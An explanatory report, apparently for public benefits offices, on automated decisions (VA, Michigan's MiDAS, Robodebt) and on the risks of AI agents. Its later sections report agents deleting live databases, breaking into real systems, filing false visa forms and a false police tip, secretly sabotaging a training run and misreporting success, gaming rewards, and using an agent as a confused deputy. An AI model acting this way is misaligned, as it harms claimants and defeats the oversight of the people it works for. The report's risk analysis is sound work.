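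Local radio station WFDD's headline about the review, *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026), confuses defects in the decisions with wrong results. Dismissing the findings as paperwork would be just as misleading, because the software failed to list the evidence in every decision sampled, which broke the law. Some of the other defects are trivial, such as the order of items on an internal sheet. The software also skipped the long explanation, but VA staff often did too, and the department dropped that requirement in March 2025. The reviewers did not sample decisions made by staff, so their figures don't show whether the software did worse than people.

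VA had known about the missing evidence for years. In April 2020, one of its analysts reported in the department's defect-tracking system that automated decisions listed only the death certificate. The service in charge closed the report the same month and changed nothing. It reasoned that listing the application in the letter and the death certificate in the decision would satisfy the law. The problem was still there in 2023 and 2024, and the reviewers found similar errors in 20 further decisions from September and October 2025.

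Routine quality checks were unlikely to find the problem again. VA's checklist for claims that staff decide covers the summary of evidence, the handling of the claim and whether the overall decision is appropriate. The checklist for automated claims mainly covered whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and been right to grant the benefit, so a decision with the right result but no reasons would pass.

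The department replied that the automated decisions comply with all legal requirements. It argued that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings and doesn't specify whether they belong in the decision or the letter. That argument would justify a short list, but not a generic attachment with no findings about the claimant. The department's own staff had accepted this criticism in May 2025. The department agreed to improve the checklist but not to make it identical to the one for staff, which it said exists to catch "human variance" that rule-based software doesn't have. It also planned to improve the explanations and letters on a new platform by the end of October 2026. In July, VA OIG closed its recommendation on the checklist but kept open the one to make the decisions and letters comply with the law.

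The review also raised the question of who was supposed to decide claims. A 2022 law asked VA to describe to Congress how its modernisation plan would follow certain principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". VA did not disclose in the plan that software was granting some claims from start to finish. The department's lawyers considered the principles aspirational because the law uses the word "should". A VA official assured Congress that AI was not making final decisions on claims, according to U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs; GAO Warns of Unintended Consequences*. That can be true even though software was granting claims, if "AI" excludes software with fixed rules. A threat model should therefore record whether a person decides each case, whatever the office calls the technology.

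### How Michigan's software found fraud

Unlike VA's software, which could only grant benefits, the Michigan unemployment agency's software accused people of fraud and set penalties. According to Government Technology, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) did this without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015, in cases dating back to 2007.

The rule that failed averaged a person's wages over the quarter. Employers reported wages for each quarter, but entitlement to unemployment benefit depends on what a person earned in each week. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses her job and claims benefit for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. Her $6,500 in wages averages $500 a week over the 13 weeks, so she appears to have hidden $500 of earnings in every week of her claim.

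The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency attributed 72 per cent of the reversals so far that year to it (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). Staff had played some part in all of these cases. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Employers often failed to do so, and some reversals therefore mean only that nobody could prove the accusation.

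Published error rates for MiDAS range from 44 to 93 per cent, because they cover different groups of cases:

| Share of fraud findings overturned | Cases covered |
|---|---|
| 92% | Findings that people appealed |
| 93% | 22,427 findings by the computer alone, in a first review |
| 85% | 40,195 findings by the computer alone, in the final review |
| 47.5% | 14,454 findings with some staff involvement, in the interim review of May 2017 |
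| 44% | 22,589 findings that the computer began and an investigator handled, in the final review |
| 70% | All 62,784 findings in the final review |

The 92 per cent figure comes from the state auditor, who found that only 8 per cent of the fraud findings were upheld on appeal, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so this rate may not hold for everyone. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the count behind the 93 per cent figure, 20,965 of 22,427 findings. The final rates for each group come from Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), and the overall total of 43,928 reversals comes from SBAM's *UIA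 to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*.

The 93 and 85 per cent figures are compatible if the first review covered part of the larger group. The agency would then have reversed about 74 per cent of the remaining computer-only findings. The 85 per cent figure is the best measure of what the computer did by itself, because it covers the most cases and doesn't depend on who appealed. It applies only to fraud accusations, so it isn't the share of all claims that MiDAS got wrong.

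The lower rate for cases with an investigator does not prove that the investigators prevented errors, because the computer may have referred different kinds of cases to them. The agency still overturned nearly half of the results in those cases. Judges reversed or modified 41 per cent of the agency's decisions across all types of appeal in the year to September 2016, so its problems went beyond MiDAS.

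According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, most people whose fraud findings it reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. If so, the software often identified a real overpayment but wrongly classified it as fraud, which requires intent. Wage figures can't show intent, and an audit of the amounts alone would have found no error in many of these cases.

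Poor notices kept the faulty rule in place. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that a state audit in April 2016 found the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people. According to Open Minds, inadequate notices had also prevented people from appealing in time. Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, while another 62,784 went unappealed until the state reviewed them. So only about 7 per cent of the accusations received an independent hearing, although appeals usually succeeded.

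The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and finished its review two years later, when it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Those affected waited nearly nine years for a settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same mistake with a longer period. The welfare agency assessed benefits by the fortnight, but the tax office held income figures for the whole year. The scheme divided the annual figure evenly between fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half, the scheme would assign them an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight. It would then treat their truthful reports of no income as false and raise a debt.

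Averaging income gives the right answer for people whose income never changes. But people often claim unemployment benefit because their income has changed, so the rule was least accurate for the people the government applied it to. The royal commission into the scheme found that it produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the income rules in the Social Security Act, according to an overview by the financial regulator APRA (2024).

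From July 2015 to November 2019, the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people (Mortgage Business, *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*). The government's refund plan of May 2020 covered 470,000 debt notices and 373,000 people (Zhang, 2020, *Robodebt class action settles for $1.2bn*). The plan covered fewer people probably because some had never paid anything to refund. The inquiry also found that the scheme had pushed vulnerable people further into debt and caused multiple suicides (RNZ, 2025).

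The government was slow to correct the fault, even though it was public. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income for almost three more years. In 2020 it reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging. That November it agreed to repay A$751 million plus A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval. RNZ puts the total cost at A$2.4 billion. This probably includes cancelled debts, because the repayments, interest and second settlement add up to only A$1.34 billion.

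In both Michigan and Australia, the computer did the arithmetic correctly. The software would have passed a test against its specification, because the fault was in the specification. Somebody had to compare the rule with the law or with a few real pay slips to find the fault, and then needed the authority to stop the scheme.

### What a language model would change

A language-model agent could apply an unlawful rule just as widely. If the council's standing instructions tell it to divide annual income by 26 when fortnightly figures are missing, it will generally do so. A capable model might notice a letter showing that a claimant's job ended in December and ask for better figures. That would help that claimant, but it would also make the faulty instruction harder to detect, because the rule would then affect only people whose letters didn't mention a date. A lawyer should therefore check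 an agent's instructions against the law before launch, as should have happened with the averaging rules.

Language models may make missing reasons less common. VA's software couldn't detect when a case needed a fuller explanation, whereas a language model can write one specific to the claimant, in plain words and in her own language. A more serious problem is that the explanation may not reflect what caused the decision. Rule-based software can record which rule it applied and print it in the letter. A language model generates its explanation as further text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the process that produced the decision.

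A hidden passage in a tenancy agreement could lead an agent to lower a claimant's recorded income and so raise her award. The letter about the award might cite only her new rent. Liu and colleagues found a related problem in health-record tests, where models described the correct order in a note but never placed it. An agent's account can therefore differ from its actions, but the tests don't measure how often an agent would give false reasons for a benefit decision.

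False reasons also undermine appeals. A claimant who reads that the council refused her claim because of her savings will send bank statements. If the agent had confused her with a namesake, the statements may not help, and the official who hears the appeal will also consider the wrong question. The council can reduce this risk by having the agent record each finding, such as the rent or the start date, with the document that proves it. Conventional software can then calculate the award from those findings and print them in the letter, so that the stated reasons match the calculation and the claimant can see which fact is wrong. This works less well for a judgement about illness, which no formula can calculate.

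If recorded findings bind later officials, an agent's mistake may commit the office to a false finding for years. For example, if an agent wrongly records that a couple were married, a later official who merely doubts it cannot overturn it. An office with such a rule should treat each binding finding as a separate write with its own check.

An agent may also treat similar cases inconsistently. Language models can treat even identical inputs differently, as Bellibatlu and colleagues found, so VA cannot argue that its agent avoids human inconsistency by applying fixed rules. Lowering a model's randomness helps, but two claimants never submit identical files. One may write "I live by myself" and the other "my son has moved out", and an agent could treat them differently although the law does not. Caseworkers are inconsistent too, which is why VA has a checklist for them, so the fair comparison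 is with the staff the agent would replace.

A reviewer who reads one file at a time may find each decision reasonable and never notice that the agent treats similar claims differently. The council could check for this by giving the agent pairs of test cases that differ only in a legally irrelevant detail, such as the claimant's name or spelling, and comparing the awards.

Inconsistent errors also require a reviewer to read more cases. When a rule is wrong for everyone, a single file can reveal it if the reviewer looks for the right thing. If an agent wrongly refuses 0.5 per cent of claims at random, a review of 160 decisions, the number in VA OIG's sample, has only about a 55 per cent chance of including even one wrong refusal. Such errors are also harder to correct. Australia could cancel all debts based on averaging because it knew which rule had produced them, but scattered errors have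 no common rule that identifies the affected cases.

### Does the machine's letter count as a decision?

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered what happens when a computer-generated letter grants something that no official intended to grant. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million in tax, including A$335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to waive the interest. An official entered some details into a letter template, which used no AI, and sent the resulting letter without reading it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept about A$839,000, including interest, if he paid by the end of January 2015. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed most of the interest.

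All three judges agreed that the letter naturally meant the payment would settle the whole debt. Two of them still ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. The official had sent the letter but had never reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision to waive it. The two judges accepted that this might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare.

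The third judge, Duncan Kerr, doubted that they would be rare, because government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He argued that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with how offices decide in practice. He also warned that people could not rely on official letters if an office could later disown one by citing what its official had been thinking. Campbell (2018), in *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*, reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal. Prompted by the case, Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, asked whether traditional doctrines still suit automated government.

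The ruling does not settle the status of a fully automated decision. The majority described their test as a general one that might not fit every issue, and some Australian laws already provide that a computer's decision counts as the agency's own. But without such a law, an agent's letter may have no legal effect, which is a different risk from a wrong account number. A family might sign a lease because the council's agent granted them housing benefit, then learn that the council had made no legal decision. The council could also suffer if a court found that nobody had decided to raise a debt the agent had been collecting. A council should settle this before launch, either by finding a law that gives the agent's output legal effect or by having an authorised official actually consider each case.

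### European and UK rules in late 2026

Data protection law also limits automated decisions. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) describes this as a prohibition with limited exceptions. For a public body, the most useful exception is a law that authorises the automated decision and contains suitable safeguards. If a council has no such law to rely on, making its agent more accurate won't bring the decision within this exception.

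The European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, but the change has not taken effect, so the existing article still applies. An early draft by the member states appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament had not yet settled its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), and negotiations between the institutions could not begin until it did.

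The EU's AI Act will require measures such as risk management and human oversight for high-risk systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but a compromise text moved the date for such systems to 2 December 2027 (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*). The EU adopted the AI part of its legislative package on 29 June 2026 (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). If the adopted law kept the later date, an agency that launches an agent now can't assume its supplier has met these requirements.

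Britain has already replaced Article 22 in its own law with new Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The office must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The law firm Littler explains that a stricter rule remains for significant decisions based "entirely or partly" on special category data, which includes health information.

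For a British council, the legal position can therefore depend on what the agent reads. A housing benefit decision based on rent and income falls under the permissive rules. But a claimant may upload a hospital letter with her tenancy agreement, perhaps to explain why she missed a deadline. If the agent takes her illness into account, the decision is based partly on health data, and the stricter rule may apply without anyone at the council knowing. Conventional software would not use the letter, because its form has no field for it.

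## When do agents overstep with no attacker involved?

An agent can go beyond its task even when none of the documents it reads were written to deceive it. Suppose a benefits office has 3,000 unfinished cases and a manager asks its agent to reduce the backlog. The agent might close hundreds of cases that nobody has decided.

An agent may overstep because it misunderstands the task. For example, a manager tells it to "close the dormant cases", meaning those whose claimants have withdrawn. The agent instead closes every case with no new entry in six months, including those waiting for a hospital report.

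The agent may also meet the goal in a way the manager would reject. If the instruction is to get the backlog below 1,000 by Friday, the agent could ask each claimant for a document, allow one day for a reply and close the cases of those who don't answer. Nothing in the instruction rules this out.

An agent may also treat a refusal as something to get around. For example, if a benefits system won't close a case while the office owes the claimant money, the agent may set the amount owed to zero and try again.

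The claimant loses out each time, but the remedies differ. A clearer instruction would prevent the misunderstanding. The target should be based on a better measure, such as the number of cases decided correctly, although an agent may find a way to inflate that too. An agent that works around refusals should be told to stop and report when it is stuck, and software should block the workaround in case the agent continues anyway. The office may struggle to tell which problem it has, because an amount changed to zero looks the same in the log whether the agent changed it to close the case or because it misread a payment record.

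### How training can reward the wrong result

Agents may overstep partly because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many practice tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scoring has a gap, the model can learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a practice task that scored an agent only on how few cases remained open would reward it for closing cases unread.

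Anthropic reviewed its training environments in April 2026 and found reward hacking, broken tasks or faulty settings in more than 10 per cent of them, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026). To test where reward hacking can lead, the company then deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed it. In simulations, this model tried to escape its test environment, attack other systems and change its own scoring. It had done nothing comparable before the extra training.

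Bad training was more concentrated in the 80 environments than it would ordinarily be, so the experiment shows that reward hacking can produce such behaviour, but not how much of it comes from ordinary training. Still, an office that buys an agent cannot inspect the tasks used to train it.

### Deletions of live data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. By his own account, he had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. But the agent had write access to the production database, which holds the live data, and it deleted records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the records, but he tried anyway and recovered them.

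When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" after seeing empty search results. A model's stated reasons for its actions are weak evidence of the cause. The agent's false claim that the data could not be recovered is more worrying for a benefits office, because an official who believed it might start rebuilding files by hand instead of using a good backup. Replit apologised and said it would separate test databases from live ones.

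A clearer case of an agent working around an obstacle occurred in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, said that a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a problem with its login details. The agent found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which removed the live database and its backups. The hosting company later recovered the data.

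An agent can also delete records that belong to someone else. Anthropic (2026) describes a security exercise in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into the computers of a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. A real company had the same name as the fictional one. In four runs the model attacked the real company, and the incident included a bulk download of user data and the deletion of records. In its reasoning, the model recognised that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise.

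Benefits offices often create fictional claimants to test new software, and some end up in the live system. An agent told to clear these test cases could also delete the record of a real claimant with a similar name, such as someone whose surname is Test.

No public body appears to have reported a comparable deletion by its own agent. This is weak evidence of safety, because so few public bodies let agents write to their records. Smaller oversteps may also never reach the news. Upstox reported that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes took unauthorised actions, such as sending emails, to complete its tasks during Anthropic's internal pilot use. A benefits agent that emailed a landlord to chase a missing document could reveal his tenant's benefit claim while leaving every record correct.

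### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government system that it had no permission to use. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent was researching medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it retrieved public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

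OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency in charge, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and obtained a list of files. The only write OpenAI reported was a small test file, which the agent created on the server and read back. The company said its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way back in.

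The agent's task was harmless, and a human researcher who failed to get the figures would probably have requested them or used the published ones. Instead, after one public body refused the agent, it went to another public body's system. A threat model that covers only people with a reason to attack Medicare would have missed this behaviour.

The warning reached Services Australia almost three months after the incident. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an address for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message the next afternoon, almost 36 hours later, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

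The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that OpenAI disclosed unforeseen interactions between its agents and the websites of two other American agencies, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

### Visa applications and a false police tip

In October 2026, Anthropic published a report on its own models' unintended actions on other organisations' websites. Most were forms of what the company calls "persistence". Anderson's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* quotes the company's definition, in which a model that can't complete its task "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The form submissions in the report, however, have more than one cause.

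Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes two cases of agents overstepping with no attacker involved. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to fill in a form and stop before the final submission. It submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page, a mistake a human user could also make. In the other, an unreleased research model was supposed to use a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model accidentally closed it, and the model submitted the real form instead.

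The US State Department separately disclosed that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on its website. NDTV Profit reported that the department did not process them because all 20 were incomplete. Anthropic's report doesn't name the agency that received the research model's form, so it is unclear whether that form was one of the 20.

Sources also disagree about when most of the applications arrived. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), which cites a State Department official, dates 19 of them to August 2025 and the other to May 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) and HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026) date the 19 to August 2026. Anthropic's report can't settle this because it doesn't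 name most of the organisations involved. If the earlier date is right, the applications were in a government system for more than a year before anyone there knew what they were.

The homicide tip came from a more open-ended test, in which Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026, it worked on a Philadelphia police page that collects information about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form and wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page described no suspect. It left the optional name and contact fields blank. The site's spam filter caught the tip before any investigator saw it.

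Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the instructions barred the model from creating accounts or making destructive submissions, but did not mention forms in general. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it says this view may change with further analysis. If so, the model met its goal in a way the goal's owner would reject. It produced the realistic example the task called for, but also sent it to the police.

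Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

| Event | Agent acted | Developer found out | Developer told the public body | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | 83 days |
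| Homicide tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 81 days |
| One visa application | May 2026 | Late September | 8 October | About 5 months |
| 19 visa applications | August 2025 or August 2026 | Late September 2026 | 8 October 2026 | About 14 months or 2 months |

### A sender who is neither a fraudster nor a claimant

Public bodies design their forms with two groups in mind: honest people who make mistakes and dishonest people who want something. An outside agent that submits a form during a test fits neither group, and several common defences don't work against it.

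Warnings and penalties are meant to deter people from making false statements, but an agent has no fear of prosecution, and its operator may not know that it has submitted anything. Many benefits forms end with a declaration that false statements are an offence. Pennsylvania also makes it a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing that one has none, but as Geo News notes, the law applies to "a person".

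Fraud checks have a similar weakness because they look for someone who stands to gain. They may flag ten claims that share a bank account, or a rent far above the local average. An agent that fills in a form as an exercise leaves no such pattern. A person testing a website tends to type "test" in every box, but a language model will produce an ordinary name, a believable date of birth and a local street.

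Details that an agent invents could match a real person in a benefits office's records. Suppose an agent practises on a council's change-of-address form and invents a Sarah Jones born on 4 March 1985. If the council has a claimant with that name and date of birth, her next letters may go to an invented address. This could happen without any error on her part or anyone targeting her, and the person who started the test may live on another continent.

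The real-world impact has been small so far (Anthropic calls it minimal), partly because of the public bodies' ordinary checks. The State Department did not process incomplete applications, and the police had a spam filter. But a more capable agent would be better at filling in every compulsory field, and the filter may have reacted to something incidental, such as the missing contact details. Witnesses to a murder may have good reasons to leave those out, so the police can't reject every anonymous tip.

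Such delays can lengthen T, the time to correction in the formula for standing wrong records. If a false submission has changed a record and the affected person doesn't notice, the correction may have to wait until the developer reads its own logs, which took about two months or more in these cases. The developer also has to identify the right public body and reach someone there who understands the message. Services Australia's experience suggests that an inbox for security tips works only if somebody reads it every day and knows whom to tell.

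Once the message arrives, the office needs to find the submission. The Philadelphia police could do this because the site had kept the tip even after marking it as spam. A council that stores only the resulting address, and not the form that prompted it, would have to ask the developer for the name the agent had invented, which the developer might no longer have.

The American government now expects AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately. Its new Super Intelligence Force announced this on the day of Anthropic's report but did not specify penalties, according to PJ Media. Immediate disclosure also would not have helped during the two months when Anthropic did not know about the tip. The expectation covers developers, but anyone can run an outside agent. A small firm that tests a form-filling agent on a council's website may never check where its forms went.

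### Agents that changed records in simulations

In the cases above, an agent given one task did something else along the way. In simulations, agents have also falsified records because the content of the work conflicted with another aim. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models from six developers in fictional workplaces, deliberately searching for serious failures. In one group of cases, agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what would happen later. A benefits agent that only sorts claims into "routine" and "investigate" could influence outcomes in the same way, even without permission to change awards.

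In the most detailed experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as an agent at a fictional AI research project. The agent had objected to a planned training run, and the project lead had overruled it. It then replaced a data file with one of the same shape containing only zeros. The run finished without an error message, and the agent reported that it had completed successfully. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked whether anything was missing from its report. In record-keeping terms, the agent had deliberately introduced a silent error.

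Each model went through the scenario 20 times. Gemini interfered secretly in 11 runs and openly in another eight. Kimi K2.6 did so secretly once, and the other ten models never interfered secretly. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, changed or halted the work without permission in 13 of its 20 runs, but told the team.

Open interference is less dangerous for a record system, because staff know what to reverse. But if a benefits agent concluded that a new rule was unfair and put every affected claim on hold, the claimants would still go without money while the office sorted it out.

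In another scenario, a company founder asked GPT-5.5 to tidy a list of assets that showed a $35,000 payment to himself. He said the entry was outdated. The agent replaced the entry with a general reserve, although it had seen other documents that made the request suspicious. It later refused to rewrite board minutes to show approval for the payment. In a different run, GPT-5.5 recognised the fraud and warned the investors after the founder told it to stop acting.

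These runs involve opposite risks, and a threat model has to cover both. A council would not want an agent to delete a caseworker's awkward note before an appeal because a manager called it out of date, or to send confidential files to a claimant's lawyer whenever the agent suspected wrongdoing. In both cases, the safe response is to leave the file alone and refer the matter to an official the council has chosen in advance.

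### Test set-ups or models?

All the documented incidents with outside agents happened in tests or internal use at AI companies, and considerable evidence suggests that badly built tests may be at fault. The Opus 4.7 incident was one of four in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises, all built by the same outside partner. Each prompt told the model it had no internet access when it did, and none specified which systems it was allowed to attack. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the "evaluation supply chain" rather than four separate model failures. Many of the October cases also began with unclear or impossible tasks.

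Anthropic's first account, on 30 July, similarly described the incidents known at that time as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. In September, the company said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs. It now attributed the incidents partly to two faults in the models. One was "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was "recklessness", a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

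The best evidence for this change comes from experiments in which researchers edited what a model had seen, then reran it from a chosen point in the incident. If the false statement about internet access had caused the behaviour, better information should have stopped it. This largely happened with Opus 4.7, which went ahead with the attack much less often once the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

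Claude Mythos 5 responded differently. In its incident, it had repeatedly written that everything was simulated while publishing a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of evidence without the task history were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but usually did not when doing so would have ended its task.

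A third model, which Anthropic uses for research, stopped when it identified its target as real. This may have been chance, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

Differences between models also suggest that the set-ups are not the only cause. Anthropic ran several models through a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The models all faced the same flawed exercise, so the difference must come from the models. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

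Some uncertainty remains because Anthropic was assessing its own models, and its attempts to read their internal states gave only weak evidence. It found no single cause in its training, and the rate of biased reasoning did not rise as training went on. METR, an independent AI evaluator, has begun its own investigation. The UK AI Security Institute had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in its own tests and said it was not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

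The two readings are compatible. A faulty set-up gave each model the opportunity to overstep, and the model's tendencies affected whether it did. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes Anthropic as blaming both. The set-up errors are hardly reassuring for a public body, because an agent that is safe only when perfectly configured would not be safe in most benefits offices. Government IT has the same kinds of error: accounts have access that nobody remembers granting, test systems turn out to be connected to live ones, and two offices have nearly identical names.

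### How far tests predict what happens in an office

Agents will probably overstep less often in ordinary use. In the security exercises, the models were told to attack something and ran without the filters that come with released products. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviours in these incidents. Lynch and colleagues kept adjusting their scenarios until they found failures, and they warn against using their failure rates to rank models. A council's change-of-address work contains far less that could provoke an agent to overstep.

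The available figures from wider use are much lower than those from targeted tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on an earlier model called Mythos Preview, reports destructive behaviour at rates of 18 to 25 per cent in tests designed to provoke it. Routine monitoring found attempts to bypass restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the model's responses. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, a benefits agent producing 5,000 responses a day would make one such attempt every two days. Most would probably be trivial, but an office with thousands of claimants would need to plan for them.

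Anthropic's search of its own logs also suggests that the worst cases are rare. It scanned about 481 million transcripts, picked out 9.2 million for closer review, mostly because they showed signs of internet access, and found no incidents as serious as the four it already knew about. Those four involved seven runs, or fewer than one per million of the transcripts reviewed. But Anthropic was searching for break-ins, so it would not have counted an agent that closed a case by setting the claimant's award to zero. In most of the transcripts, the model also probably had no public record to damage.

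Tests can also make an agent look safer than it is. Upstox reports that Opus 4.6 generally followed safety expectations more closely when it suspected it was being tested. Monitoring can also miss unsafe behaviour. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's statements that everything was simulated. An office that reviews its agent's notes could make the same mistake if the agent wrongly writes that a claimant has withdrawn.

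Small tests can also miss secret interference. A model that interfered in 14 per cent of runs would have about a 5 per cent chance of showing no interference in 20 runs, so a clean result at that size rules out very little. Anthropic's pre-release tests were far larger but still gave no warning of the September findings, because none of them combined mixed signs of a simulation with a task that had no permitted solution.

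A benefits office can fill part of this gap itself by giving the agent tasks it can't properly finish. It could set up a copy of the record system with fictional claimants, ask the agent to close a case that lacks a medical report, and set the system to reject the closure. It could then measure how often the agent stops and reports the problem. The office should repeat the test hundreds of times with different obstacles and compare the database before and after each run. It should also make sure the copy has no connection to the live system.

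## Do permission limits and human approval stop wrongful actions?

A benefits office can restrict what its agent can do and require an official to approve the remaining actions. Restrictions work well against actions the agent never needs to take, such as overwriting thousands of account numbers in one night. They do little to prevent wrong entries in fields the agent has to edit. Offices usually count on human approval to catch those errors, but people who approve an agent's actions one at a time often stop reading them.

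### The confused deputy

Suppose a council lets its caseworkers open only their own team's files. One caseworker tries to open her former husband's claim, and the benefits system denies her access. She asks the council's agent to look it up instead. The agent works for every team, so its account can open every file, and it tells her where he now lives. She could also ask it to "correct" his address to one she chose, and the council would send his next letter there.

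The agent has become a confused deputy, although the caseworker used no hidden text or technical skill. Tallam explains that a confused deputy fails to separate the authority to act from the choice of what to act on. Here the caseworker chose the file, the agent supplied the authority, and no software checked whether she had any right to that file. In 2026, attackers took over prominent Instagram accounts simply by asking an AI account-recovery assistant for them, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta AI Hands Over High Profile Instagram Accounts to Hackers*.

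The log looks legitimate because the benefits system records which account opened the file, and the agent's account had permission. An auditor who searches the log for caseworkers who opened other teams' files won't find the caseworker who asked the agent to open this one. Software that looks for unusual behaviour might notice a caseworker opening a stranger's file for the first time, but it probably won't notice the agent doing so, because the agent opens thousands of files a day. If the office keeps the agent's chat history, her request may still be there, but somebody would have to think to compare it with the log.

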